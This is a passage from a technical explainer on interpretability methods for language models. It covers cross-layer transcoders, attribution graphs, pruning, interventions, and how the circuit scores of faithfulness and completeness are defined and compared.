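The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates the number of active features. The factor ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's decoder vectors. It serves the same purpose as requiring SAE directions to have length 1.

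The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

CLT features write to many layers because models often amplify the same signal repeatedly. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal would otherwise become hard to notice. Per-layer transcoders, which are trained on each layer separately, represent this amplification as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with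 the CLT. If a model amplified the plural signal from "keys" over five layers, a CLT graph could show one node where a per-layer graph would show five.

The shorter path may also be wrong. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also occurs in the original model, the CLT reproduces the right activations through a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

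### Two replacement models

A trained CLT can replace all the MLP layers at once, producing what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. This model computes attention as usual but uses the CLT's reconstruction of each MLP output. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with confidence below 80%, which excludes the easiest cases.

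A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. The answers differ partly because errors accumulate. A slightly wrong output in one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was trained only on inputs from the original model.

Attribution graphs therefore describe a *local* replacement model, which researchers build anew for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its activations.
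2. Fix all attention patterns at the values they had in this run.
3. Fix the normalisation denominators too. (The model rescales the residual stream before each layer by dividing it by a measure of its size, which would otherwise be another nonlinear step.)
4. Replace each MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction, and add the difference between the two back in as a constant.

The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. Even an untrained CLT would give this perfect match, because the added constants would make up for all its errors, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. The model should therefore be judged by how much of the output depends on those constants, and by whether it still behaves like the original when somebody changes an activation. Ameisen and colleagues call the second property mechanistic faithfulness.

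### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node. For "The keys to the cabinet" in the 18-layer model, counting one token per word, they are:

- five embedding nodes, one for each token;
- a feature node for each active feature at each position, or about 440 in all at the average rate of 88 per token;
- 85 error nodes, one at each position for each of the 17 layers that have an MLP;
- output nodes for the most likely next tokens.

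The open implementation of the method described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) takes just enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the change in the target's pre-activation per unit of the source. (The pre-activation is the value before JumpReLU is applied.) For two CLT features,

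w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · e_t

where ℓ runs over the layers that *s* writes to before *t* takes its input. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes how something added to the residual stream at the position of *s* arrives at the position of *t*. It is a sum over all possible routes. At each layer a route either stays at its position, which changes nothing, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the signal by the attention weight and by the head's matrix W_O W_V. Routes through an MLP don't count, because they involve other features, which have their own edges. With per-layer transcoders each feature writes to one layer only, so the sum has a single term, the form that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses.

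To see how this works for agreement, let *t* be a feature at "cabinet" that promotes plural verbs, and let *s* be a plural-subject feature at "keys" with an activation of 3.0. Suppose the only route between them is one attention head, which gives "keys" a weight of 0.8, and suppose that one unit of *s*, after passing through W_O W_V, would raise *t* by 0.625 at full attention. Then w(s→t) = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. With two more sources, again with invented numbers, the inputs to *t* are:

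| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural-subject feature at "keys" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Prepositional-phrase feature at "cabinet" | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| Pre-activation of *t* | | | 1.7 |

The pre-activation is simply the sum of the incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t) = 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.7

(If a transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant.) This is an exact account of why the feature is active on this prompt. Most of the signal comes from the subject, and a little is unexplained.

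The sum applies only to the pre-activation. If the threshold of *t* is 0.5, the feature is active at 1.7. Without the plural-subject feature, the pre-activation would be 0.2, below the threshold, so the activation would drop by 1.7 to 0, even though the edge is only 1.5. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, also favors decomposing the pre-activation because it remains informative when the feature is inactive.

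*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of Qwen-3 models, describes these edges as exact "conditional on the model's attention patterns and layer normalization denominators". This condition matters a lot for agreement, because the 1.5 leaves out any help the plural-subject feature gives the head in finding "keys". The gradient estimates in a sparse feature circuit do include effects on attention, but only approximately.

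Computing the edges takes one backward pass for each target node. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector, with gradients blocked through MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators, and gives the weights of the edges from every earlier node. For "The keys to the cabinet", this takes about 440 passes, plus one for each output token. On long prompts, researchers can work backward from the output and compute incoming edges only for the nodes that influence it most.

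### What the graph is traced from

For an output node, the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's logit replaces the encoder vector, so the choice of output matters. Hanna and Ameisen studied sentences where the model must choose between "a" and "an". They found that only a modest share of the influence passed through features for the upcoming noun, which determines the correct article. They suggest that much of the rest passes through features that promote both articles. A graph for "are" has the same problem because it includes influence from features that promote any verb.

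The circuit-tracer library can reduce this problem because it can also start the graph from a difference of two logits, such as "are" minus "is". This brings the graph closer to the metric that Marks and colleagues used, and it still requires only one sentence. However, the graph can still include features that are irrelevant to grammatical number, such as a general noun feature that has a large edge into a feature that matters for the difference. A contrastive pair would exclude that noun feature.

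### Influence and pruning

A raw graph is too big to read. A graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B has 600 to 5,000 features, according to Birardi and Paulo (2026) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each one influences the output, both directly and through other nodes.

They first replace every edge with its absolute value and divide by the total input to the target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example the absolute values sum to 2.1, and the three sources get shares of 0.71, 0.10 and 0.19. Let A now be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the influence along paths of one step, A² along paths of two steps, and so on, with the shares multiplied along each path. The total is

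B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops.

Suppose the plural-verb feature *t* supplies 60% of the input to the "are" node, and the plural-subject feature supplies another 10% directly. The plural-subject feature's influence on "are" is then 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.71, or about 0.53. The error node's influence is 0.60 × 0.19, or about 0.11. If the graph has several output nodes, the method averages a node's influence over them, weighted by each token's probability.

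Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it doesn't show whether a feature supports or opposes the output. The prepositional-phrase feature works against the plural verb, but it has a positive influence of about 0.06, the same as if it supported the verb. Two strong inputs that cancel each other would both look important, although their combined effect is zero. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide to which features to examine, but the signs of the edges have to come from the original graph.

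Pruning then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps those at the top until they account for 80% of the total. Next, it scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's own influence, and keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues found that this typically reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of about 500.

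These thresholds are arbitrary, as the researchers say, and they greatly affect what the reader sees. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. The completeness score, which is the share of the important nodes' input that the graph explained, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58. But a cumulative threshold is less likely than the fixed cutoff of Marks and colleagues to drop many weak features that matter together, because it keeps adding nodes until it reaches 80%.

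### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many nodes do nearly the same thing. In a prompt where the model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three features into a supernode. The boxes in published diagrams are usually supernodes.

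Grouping is necessary partly because features tend to be narrower than the concepts people look for. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Similarly, a model may have no single "plural subject" feature, only a collection of features for plural subjects in particular contexts. Graphs for two sentences are hard to compare partly because different features from the same group may be active in each.

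Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues include in their paper an agreement graph with such groups for Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The keys on the cabinet". One feature in that model appears to activate at the ends of plural noun subjects. An explanation of agreement needs this kind of feature, but the graph is an illustration, and the paper's interventions are on other prompts.

People mostly group features into supernodes by hand, and Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate of about two hours to read one graph. Their method automates the grouping. It tests each feature on four or five related prompts, records where the feature is most active, and sorts features by fixed rules. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

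Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about 49 other states by suppressing one set of supernodes and amplifying another. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with groups made by a person, and none with random features. On other subjects, success rates ranged from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters. These rates count the best result from several combinations and strengths for each pair, though the random features had the same advantage. Nobody has shown yet that the rules work for grammatical features, which are less tied to particular words.

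### Checking a graph by intervention

An attribution graph is a set of predictions about the original model. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change the activation of a feature or supernode in that model and observe how later features and the output change. They usually multiply the activation by −1. Setting it to zero often has too little effect, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism and the rest continues to work.

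A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding its changed output at each layer during a normal run could count the same effect twice, once directly and once through the layers in between. The researchers avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute the changed MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them at those values. The model then runs normally from the end of the range, except that its attention patterns stay fixed. An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the range and so includes knock-on effects there, but its errors can build up.

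In the agreement example, multiplying the plural-subject feature by −1 changes the pre-activation of *t* to −1.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −1.3, which switches *t* off. Observing this would be only weak evidence for the graph. With attention fixed, the intervention repeats almost the same linear calculation that produced the edge, so direct effects are nearly certain to match the prediction. A stronger test is whether the change to *t* then lowers "are" relative to "is", which depends on later layers of the original model.

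Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues demonstrate such a test on Gemma-2-2B. Given a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin" with probability 0.44. They then multiplied the features for Texas by −4 and set features for California to ten times their activation on a similar prompt about Oakland. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 0.30, and "Austin" fell to 0.09. This is good evidence that the features can control the answer, but weaker evidence that they do so in normal use, because ordinary text would hardly ever produce activations of that size.

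### Weights that apply to every prompt

A graph for one sentence cannot show how the model handles agreement in general. Transcoders may help, because part of each edge doesn't depend on the prompt. If two features are at the same position, their connection through the residual stream is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors in the layers between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight.

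Virtual weights are misleading on their own because millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers correct for this by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together in ordinary text. Many more of the top connections made sense after this correction, but the ranking then depended heavily on these statistics. A more basic problem for agreement across a phrase is that these virtual weights leave out attention, whose weights differ from sentence to sentence. The step from "keys" to "cabinet" runs through attention.

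### Tools and costs

Most researchers who want an attribution graph don't need to train anything. The circuit-tracer library, which two Anthropic fellows wrote with mentors at the company, computes, prunes and displays graphs and runs interventions. It works with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, and a free online GPU with 15 GB of memory is enough for Gemma-2-2B. When Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues published the library, they had tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its package page now lists transcoders for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

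Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers the same functions for a few models without programming. It has also added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS whose graphs include attention (Neuronpedia, 2026).

Training a new CLT is a much larger job. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. They estimate 3,844 hours for a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, trained on three times as much text. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training CLTs, to train one for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

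Most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. The CLT for Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. If every feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, there are 136 pairs of layers and therefore about 8.9 million decoder vectors. At 2,048 dimensions each, these vectors contain about 18 billion parameters, while the language model itself has little more than 1 billion. The training data also takes a lot of storage, because it consists of activations from every layer. Draye and colleagues compressed theirs from about 20 TB to 4 TB.

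Per-layer transcoders have far fewer parameters than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with the same number of features. But Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did as well or better for the same training compute, because CLTs needed fewer features to reach a given quality. They also report that per-layer transcoders, and even plain neurons, can produce useful graphs.

### The two methods compared

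Both methods can be applied to the same sentence, but their edge weights measure different effects. In a sparse feature circuit, an edge weight measures an effect on the task metric, such as the log-odds of "are" against "is", while in an attribution graph it measures an effect on the node the edge points to.

| | Sparse feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | SAE features and errors, from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | Transcoder features that replace the MLPs, plus token embeddings, errors and output logits |
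| Scope | Usually a task, averaged over many sentences | One prompt |
| Choice of nodes | Estimated indirect effect on the metric above a fixed threshold | Largest influence on the output over all paths, up to a cumulative share |
| Type of edge | Gradient estimate of the effect on the metric by way of the target node | Direct linear effect on the target's pre-activation, exact for the local replacement model |
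| Contrastive pair | Standard for agreement; without one, the method compares with zero | Not needed; a difference of two logits can serve as the target |
| Attention | Patterns can change, so effects on them count, though only approximately | Patterns are fixed; the graph includes what heads copy but not why they attend where they do |

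## What do faithfulness and completeness mean?

Anyone who builds a circuit or an attribution graph has to say how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for. Most papers report two scores for this, faithfulness and completeness, but calculate them differently, so a completeness of 0.9 is good for an attribution graph but very bad for a sparse feature circuit.

### Damaging the circuit and the model in the same way

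Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect object identification by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A minimal circuit contains no irrelevant nodes. The formulas below follow *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a critique by Niels and Iván from the winter of 2023–24. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without the nodes in K. F(C) is the average logit difference after ablating everything outside C.

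- Faithfulness: |F(C) − F(M)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every node *v* in C, there should be a subset K of the other nodes for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

In GPT-2 small, F(M) is 3.56 on this task. A circuit that scored 4.5 by itself would be less faithful than one that scored 3.4, because faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's score matches the full model's.

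The completeness test removes the same nodes from the circuit and from the model and checks whether performance drops equally in both. Niels and Iván give an example with a task in two halves. Node A does the first half. Node B₁ does the second half and suppresses B₂, which takes over only if B₁ is missing. The full model and the circuit {A, B₁} both score 1, so the circuit is faithful. But if we remove B₁ from both, the circuit's score falls to 0.5 while the model's stays at 1, because the circuit lacks B₂. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small behave like B₂.

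Minimality allows removing other nodes before testing a node, for the same reason. In the circuit {A, B₁, B₂}, removing only B₂ doesn't change the score, so B₂ would look irrelevant. But after B₁ is removed, removing B₂ lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

Testing every subset is impractical, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, even ignoring token positions. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built node by node to maximize the difference between the circuit and the full model. A circuit that passes these tests could still fail on a subset that wasn't tested.

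Niels and Iván also object to the formulas themselves. When K is empty, the completeness formula turns into the faithfulness formula, so every unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete, and the second score may add nothing to the first. Extra nodes can also make a circuit fail. Suppose that node A does the whole task and that two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit made up of A and the +1 node fails the completeness test, and it passes once we *remove* the +1 node, which is odd behaviour for a test of whether something is missing. (The example assumes zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace each constant with itself, and the problem would not arise in this form.)

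Minimality also depends on how finely we divide the model. If we treat the +1 and −1 nodes as one node, removing it doesn't change the output, so a circuit that contains it isn't minimal. If we treat them as two, removing either one ruins the output, so the same circuit is minimal. This matters for feature circuits because features are a much finer division than attention heads.

### The share of performance that a circuit keeps

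Marks and colleagues turned faithfulness into a ratio:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average task metric when every node outside the circuit C is set to its mean value for that token position. In the empty circuit, ∅, every node is set to its mean, so the activations reflect the kind of sentence in the dataset but not the particular sentence. A score of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it performs no better than the empty circuit.

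Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 and the circuit alone favours it by 3. If the empty circuit has no preference, faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75. But the empty circuit might favour the right verb by 1, perhaps because the model leans towards singular verbs and the test set has more singular subjects than plural ones. Faithfulness counts only what the circuit adds to this baseline, so it would be (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67.

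The ratio makes tasks easier to compare, because a logit difference of 3 is most of what pythia-1b produces when a phrase intervenes but less than half of what it produces in the simple case. However, the score exceeds 1 if the circuit omits nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the averages. Errors on different sentences can also cancel, because m is an average. If the model gives a logit difference of 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit gives 8 on one and 0 on the other, faithfulness is 1.

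Marks and colleagues calculated their scores on sentences they had not used to find the circuits. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers mostly respond to specific tokens, which the new sentences might not contain. This leaves the first two of Pythia-70M's six layers untested. Their 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause has a faithfulness of 0.21, which means that by itself it retains about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb.

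Completeness is the same ratio for the complement, which is everything in the model except the circuit:

completeness(C) = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal completeness score is 0. If the rest of the model can still produce the right verb after we ablate the circuit, the circuit is missing something. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas on the same agreement sentences, with the logit difference as the metric.

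If K is the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues' older formula becomes |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, the absolute value of the numerator in the new ratio. The newer test therefore checks one subset out of millions. It takes far less computation, and its result doesn't depend on which subsets someone samples, but it can miss gaps that the older test would have found.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a general move towards tests that remove the whole circuit, partly because sampling too few subsets gave unreliable results. They measure how far the model's output changes when they remove the circuit, so for them a large value is good.

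### When the model has two paths

Two cases show why neither ratio is enough. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit, and two paths carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb position. The proposed circuit contains only the first path, so its complement contains only the second.

If either path suffices, the circuit alone gives 4, so its faithfulness is 1. But the complement also gives 4, so the completeness score is 1, the worst possible result. If the model needs both paths, the circuit alone gives 0, so its faithfulness is 0. The complement also gives 0, so the completeness score is 0, which is ideal. In the third row of the table, each path contributes 2 and the model adds them up.

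| How the paths combine | Circuit alone | Complement alone | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Completeness (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either path suffices | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The contributions add up | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A good faithfulness or completeness score means little without the other. All three circuits omit half of the mechanism, yet the first would look like a full explanation if we reported only faithfulness. The second would too if we reported only completeness, although it can't do the task at all. A circuit with both paths scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness in every row.

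Chen and colleagues call these cases OR, AND and ADDER gates and work out which connections a circuit needs for the best faithfulness and the best completeness. Both require every connection into the ADDER gates. The best faithfulness also requires every connection into the AND gates but only one into each OR gate, and the best completeness requires the reverse. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to throw away backup paths.

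The direction of the search matters too. If we start with a normal run and corrupt one path of an OR gate, nothing changes, so the path looks unimportant. If we start with a corrupted run and restore that path, the output recovers and the path looks important. For an AND gate it is the other way round. Most methods for finding circuits work in the first direction, and so does the indirect effect that Marks and colleagues estimate, since it changes one node in a run on the clean sentence. (Their version of integrated gradients helps somewhat, because it moves many nodes at once.)

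Chen and colleagues searched in both directions for a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and sorted the connections by which search found them. They then removed one or two connections into the same node. For the supposed OR gates, removing one had little effect on the output, while for the AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. These results are what we would expect if the labels were right, but they are not wholly independent evidence, because the labels came from interventions on the same connections.

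A circuit can score perfectly on both measures and still lack a relevant component. Suppose that a feature S registers the subject's number and that either of two heads, H₁ or H₂, can carry it to the verb position. The circuit {S, H₁} gives the full difference of 4, so its faithfulness is 1. The complement contains H₂ but not S, so H₂ has nothing to carry and the complement gives 0. Both scores are perfect, but the circuit omits H₂, which could do the same job as H₁. Wang and colleagues' test would reveal this omission if K = {H₁} were one of the sets tested, because removing H₁ reduces the circuit's difference to 0 but leaves the model's at 4.

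The two ratios also don't penalise size. The whole model, treated as a circuit, has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Marks and colleagues therefore lower the node threshold step by step and plot both scores against the number of nodes. A circuit is interesting if it scores well with few nodes. This is a looser requirement than minimality, because a small circuit can still contain a useless node.

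### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues use two other measures, which also work for a single attention head or neuron. Both depend on the agreement gap G, the average logit difference in favour of the verb that fits the base sentence. With "The key to the cabinet" as the base sentence, G is the preference for "is" over "are". Let G_b be the gap on the base sentence and G_s the gap on the other sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", where it should be negative. Then

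necessity(C) = (G_b − G_avg) / G_b

sufficiency(C) = (G_b − G_swap) / (G_b − G_s)

G_avg is the gap on the base sentence after mean-ablating C, and G_swap is the gap after giving C its activations from the other sentence. The ideal value is 1 for both.

For the head in pythia-1b described earlier, necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48 = 0.67, and sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96 = 0.68. The measures have different denominators because ablation can at most remove the preference, while a swap can reverse it.

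Necessity is closely related to completeness as Marks and colleagues define it. If the empty circuit has no preference, completeness is G_avg/G_b, so necessity is 1 minus completeness. The head would have a completeness of 0.33. In the two-path example, each path has a necessity of 0 if either path is enough on its own, and 1 if the model needs both.

Sufficiency and faithfulness differ more. Measuring faithfulness means ablating everything outside the circuit, which for a single head would include the parts that supply its input. A head that carried the whole signal could then score close to 0, because no signal would reach it. Sufficiency avoids this problem because the swapped activations come from an intact run on the other sentence, and the rest of the model still processes the base sentence. Yao and colleagues say they preferred sufficiency because it is hard to define a circuit's complement,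 especially for single components.

However, the rest of the model still contains the original number, so the result of a swap depends on the component's effect relative to everything else. If either of two paths is enough on its own, swapping one makes their signals conflict. If those signals cancel, the gap falls from 4 to 0, halfway to −4, and the path has a sufficiency of 0.5 even though its faithfulness is 1. Faithfulness is closer to the everyday meaning of "sufficient" in this case.

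To choose a circuit's size, Yao and colleagues rank the neurons by estimated effect and take the smallest top-ranked group for which faithfulness and completeness both reach 50%. This is a fairly low threshold, since half of the agreement gap may still come from outside the circuit.

### How much of an attribution graph is explained

None of these measures transfers directly to attribution graphs, because the local replacement model matches the original output by construction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, using two scores that *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes out in full.

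Both scores use the shares and total influences from the pruning procedure. Every path starts at either a token or an error node, because nothing in the graph feeds into those. The total influence of the tokens and the total influence of the errors therefore add up to 1, and the replacement score is the tokens' part:

replacement = Σ (influence of each token node on the output)

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node *v* that has inputs, let f_v be the share of its input that comes from tokens and features, and let I_v be its influence on the output. The output node itself counts with I = 1. Then

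completeness = Σ I_v f_v / Σ I_v

Take a graph with one output node, two features F1 and F2, a token and some errors. The output gets 0.6 of its input from F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.1 from an error. F1 gets 0.8 from the token and 0.2 from an error, and F2 gets half from each. The replacement score is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63

The errors account for the remaining 0.37, of which 0.1 enters at the output, 0.12 through F1 and 0.15 through F2. For the completeness score, three nodes have inputs:

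| Node | Weight I_v | Explained share f_v | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| F2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1.9 | | 1.53 |

Completeness is 1.53/1.9, or about 0.81. The convention matters, because without the output node it would be 0.63/0.9 = 0.70.

The replacement score is usually lower than completeness because it counts only unbroken paths. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from explained nodes, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.41 after four. Ameisen and colleagues say that completeness gives more "partial credit".

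The graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", show this difference. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. Longer paths could explain most of the gap in replacement. Using the average path lengths from the capital-city prompt, the CLT would score 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, and the per-layer transcoders 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. These estimates must be close to the measured scores partly by luck, since they combine data from two prompts. If path length is the main cause, the CLT explains each step only slightly better and scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps.

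Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes count as errors. If we removed F2 from the small graph, the replacement score would fall to 0.48 and completeness to (0.6 + 0.48)/1.6, or about 0.68. That is why completeness fell so steeply on the acronym prompt as the pruning became stricter. A full graph's score is therefore a poor guide to the pruned version that people read, and an even poorer one to the published diagrams with a handful of supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score those diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

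Zhuo and colleagues (November 2026) report both scores for four CLTs on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. Three use TopK, which keeps only the most strongly active features, up to a fixed number. These three differ in how they divide that number between the layers.

| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, no fixed number | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
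| TopK, same number in every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK, number shared over layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK, number shared over layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The values are averages over the same 100 prompts, all of which the model completes correctly with a fairly rare word. Completeness is nearly the same for all four transcoders, while replacement varies by 0.04. The JumpReLU version has the second-best replacement score although it reconstructs the MLP outputs worst, leaving 32% of the variance unexplained compared with 27% for the best. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence. A higher score can therefore result from more active features in the graph as well as from a better transcoder.

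The completeness scores of 0.90 for the newer CLTs and 0.80 for those of Ameisen and colleagues do not show that the newer CLTs explain more, because the language models and prompts differ and one of the scores comes from a single graph. The best replacement scores, 0.617 and 0.61, are nearly equal, but that comparison has the same problem.

Neither graph score measures performance on a task. Suppose that the "are" node gets 0.9 of its input from a feature that promotes any verb, which we can trace entirely to the tokens, and 0.1 from an error node that contains all the information about grammatical number. The replacement score is 0.9 and completeness is about 0.95. But the explained part of the graph raises "is" and "are" equally, so its faithfulness on the agreement task would be 0. Tracing the graph from the logit difference would help here, because most of the influence would then come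 from the error node.

Ameisen and colleagues call the two scores "softer" measures of sufficiency, meaning how far a graph alone can explain the output. (This differs from Yao and colleagues' swap.) Ameisen and colleagues' harder measure is how often the full replacement model predicts the same token as the original, where one mistake anywhere can cause a mismatch.

### Whether the mechanism matches

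Both scores come entirely from the replacement model, so they don't measure mechanistic faithfulness. A graph could have perfect scores and still describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use.

To measure it, Ameisen and colleagues make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, let both run on, and subtract the activations from the undisturbed run. This gives two vectors at each later layer, Δ_rep and Δ_orig, which describe how each model has responded. The researchers compare the directions of the two vectors by cosine similarity,

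cos = (Δ_rep · Δ_orig) / (‖Δ_rep‖ ‖Δ_orig‖)

and also calculate a normalised squared error, which is sensitive to size. If the original responds with (2, 0) and the replacement model with (1, 0), the cosine is a perfect 1, but the replacement model has underestimated the effect by half. Dividing the squared error by the squared length of Δ_orig gives 0.25. A response of (0, 2) would have the right size and a cosine of 0.

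The result depends on the type of change. Ameisen and colleagues tried changes in random directions, changes in the directions to which features are most sensitive, and changes to the activation of an earlier feature. They consider the last type closest to what happens in normal use. The match gets worse with every layer after the change. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the measure can't detect differences in where a head would attend.

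They relate mechanistic faithfulness to necessity but consider necessity too restrictive, since mechanisms often work in parallel. If either of two paths is enough to produce the verb, ablating one leaves the verb unchanged, so that path's necessity is 0. The path may still be active on every sentence, in which case it belongs in the graph. A test that compares the effects on later features could confirm this even though the output doesn't change.

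Mechanistic faithfulness is also largely unrelated to faithfulness in the other papers. Marks and colleagues measure how much of the performance remains when only the circuit is left. Their circuit consists of the original model's activations, written as features and errors, so there is no second model that could be using a different method. Attribution graphs need the further test for mechanistic faithfulness because transcoders introduce a second model.

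### Attributions that add up

Completeness has another meaning in work on attribution, where it describes a method of scoring nodes and not a circuit. An attribution method is complete if the scores that it hands out add up to the quantity it is explaining:

Σ_v attribution(v) = m(x) − m(baseline)

Attribution scores are complete if they sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline. For example, if a logit difference of 4 comes from three nodes in one layer and the baseline is 0, scores of 2.5, 2.0 and −0.5 are complete because they sum to 4, while scores of 2.5, 2.0 and 0.5 are not because they sum to 5. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" in this sense when they describe RelP, which conserves the total score from layer to layer. In the same paper, they also use the word for the ablation score whose ideal value is 0.

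When a model multiplies two activations, as the MLP layers of many current models do, scoring each one by its value times its gradient doubles the total. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, their product is 6, but *a* gets 2 × 3 = 6 and *b* gets 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. RelP conserves the total by halving the gradient at such points, so each gets 3.

In the earlier example of two features that can substitute for each other, the integrated-gradients scores of −0.5 each add up to the whole drop in the metric. Exact patching correctly gives 0 as the effect of changing either feature alone, but its scores are not complete in this sense because they don't add up to the drop. A score from a complete set of attributions therefore may not predict the effect of intervening on its node. Complete attributions can also be spread over a large circuit, because a method can divide the total evenly among ten thousand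 neurons and still account for all of it.

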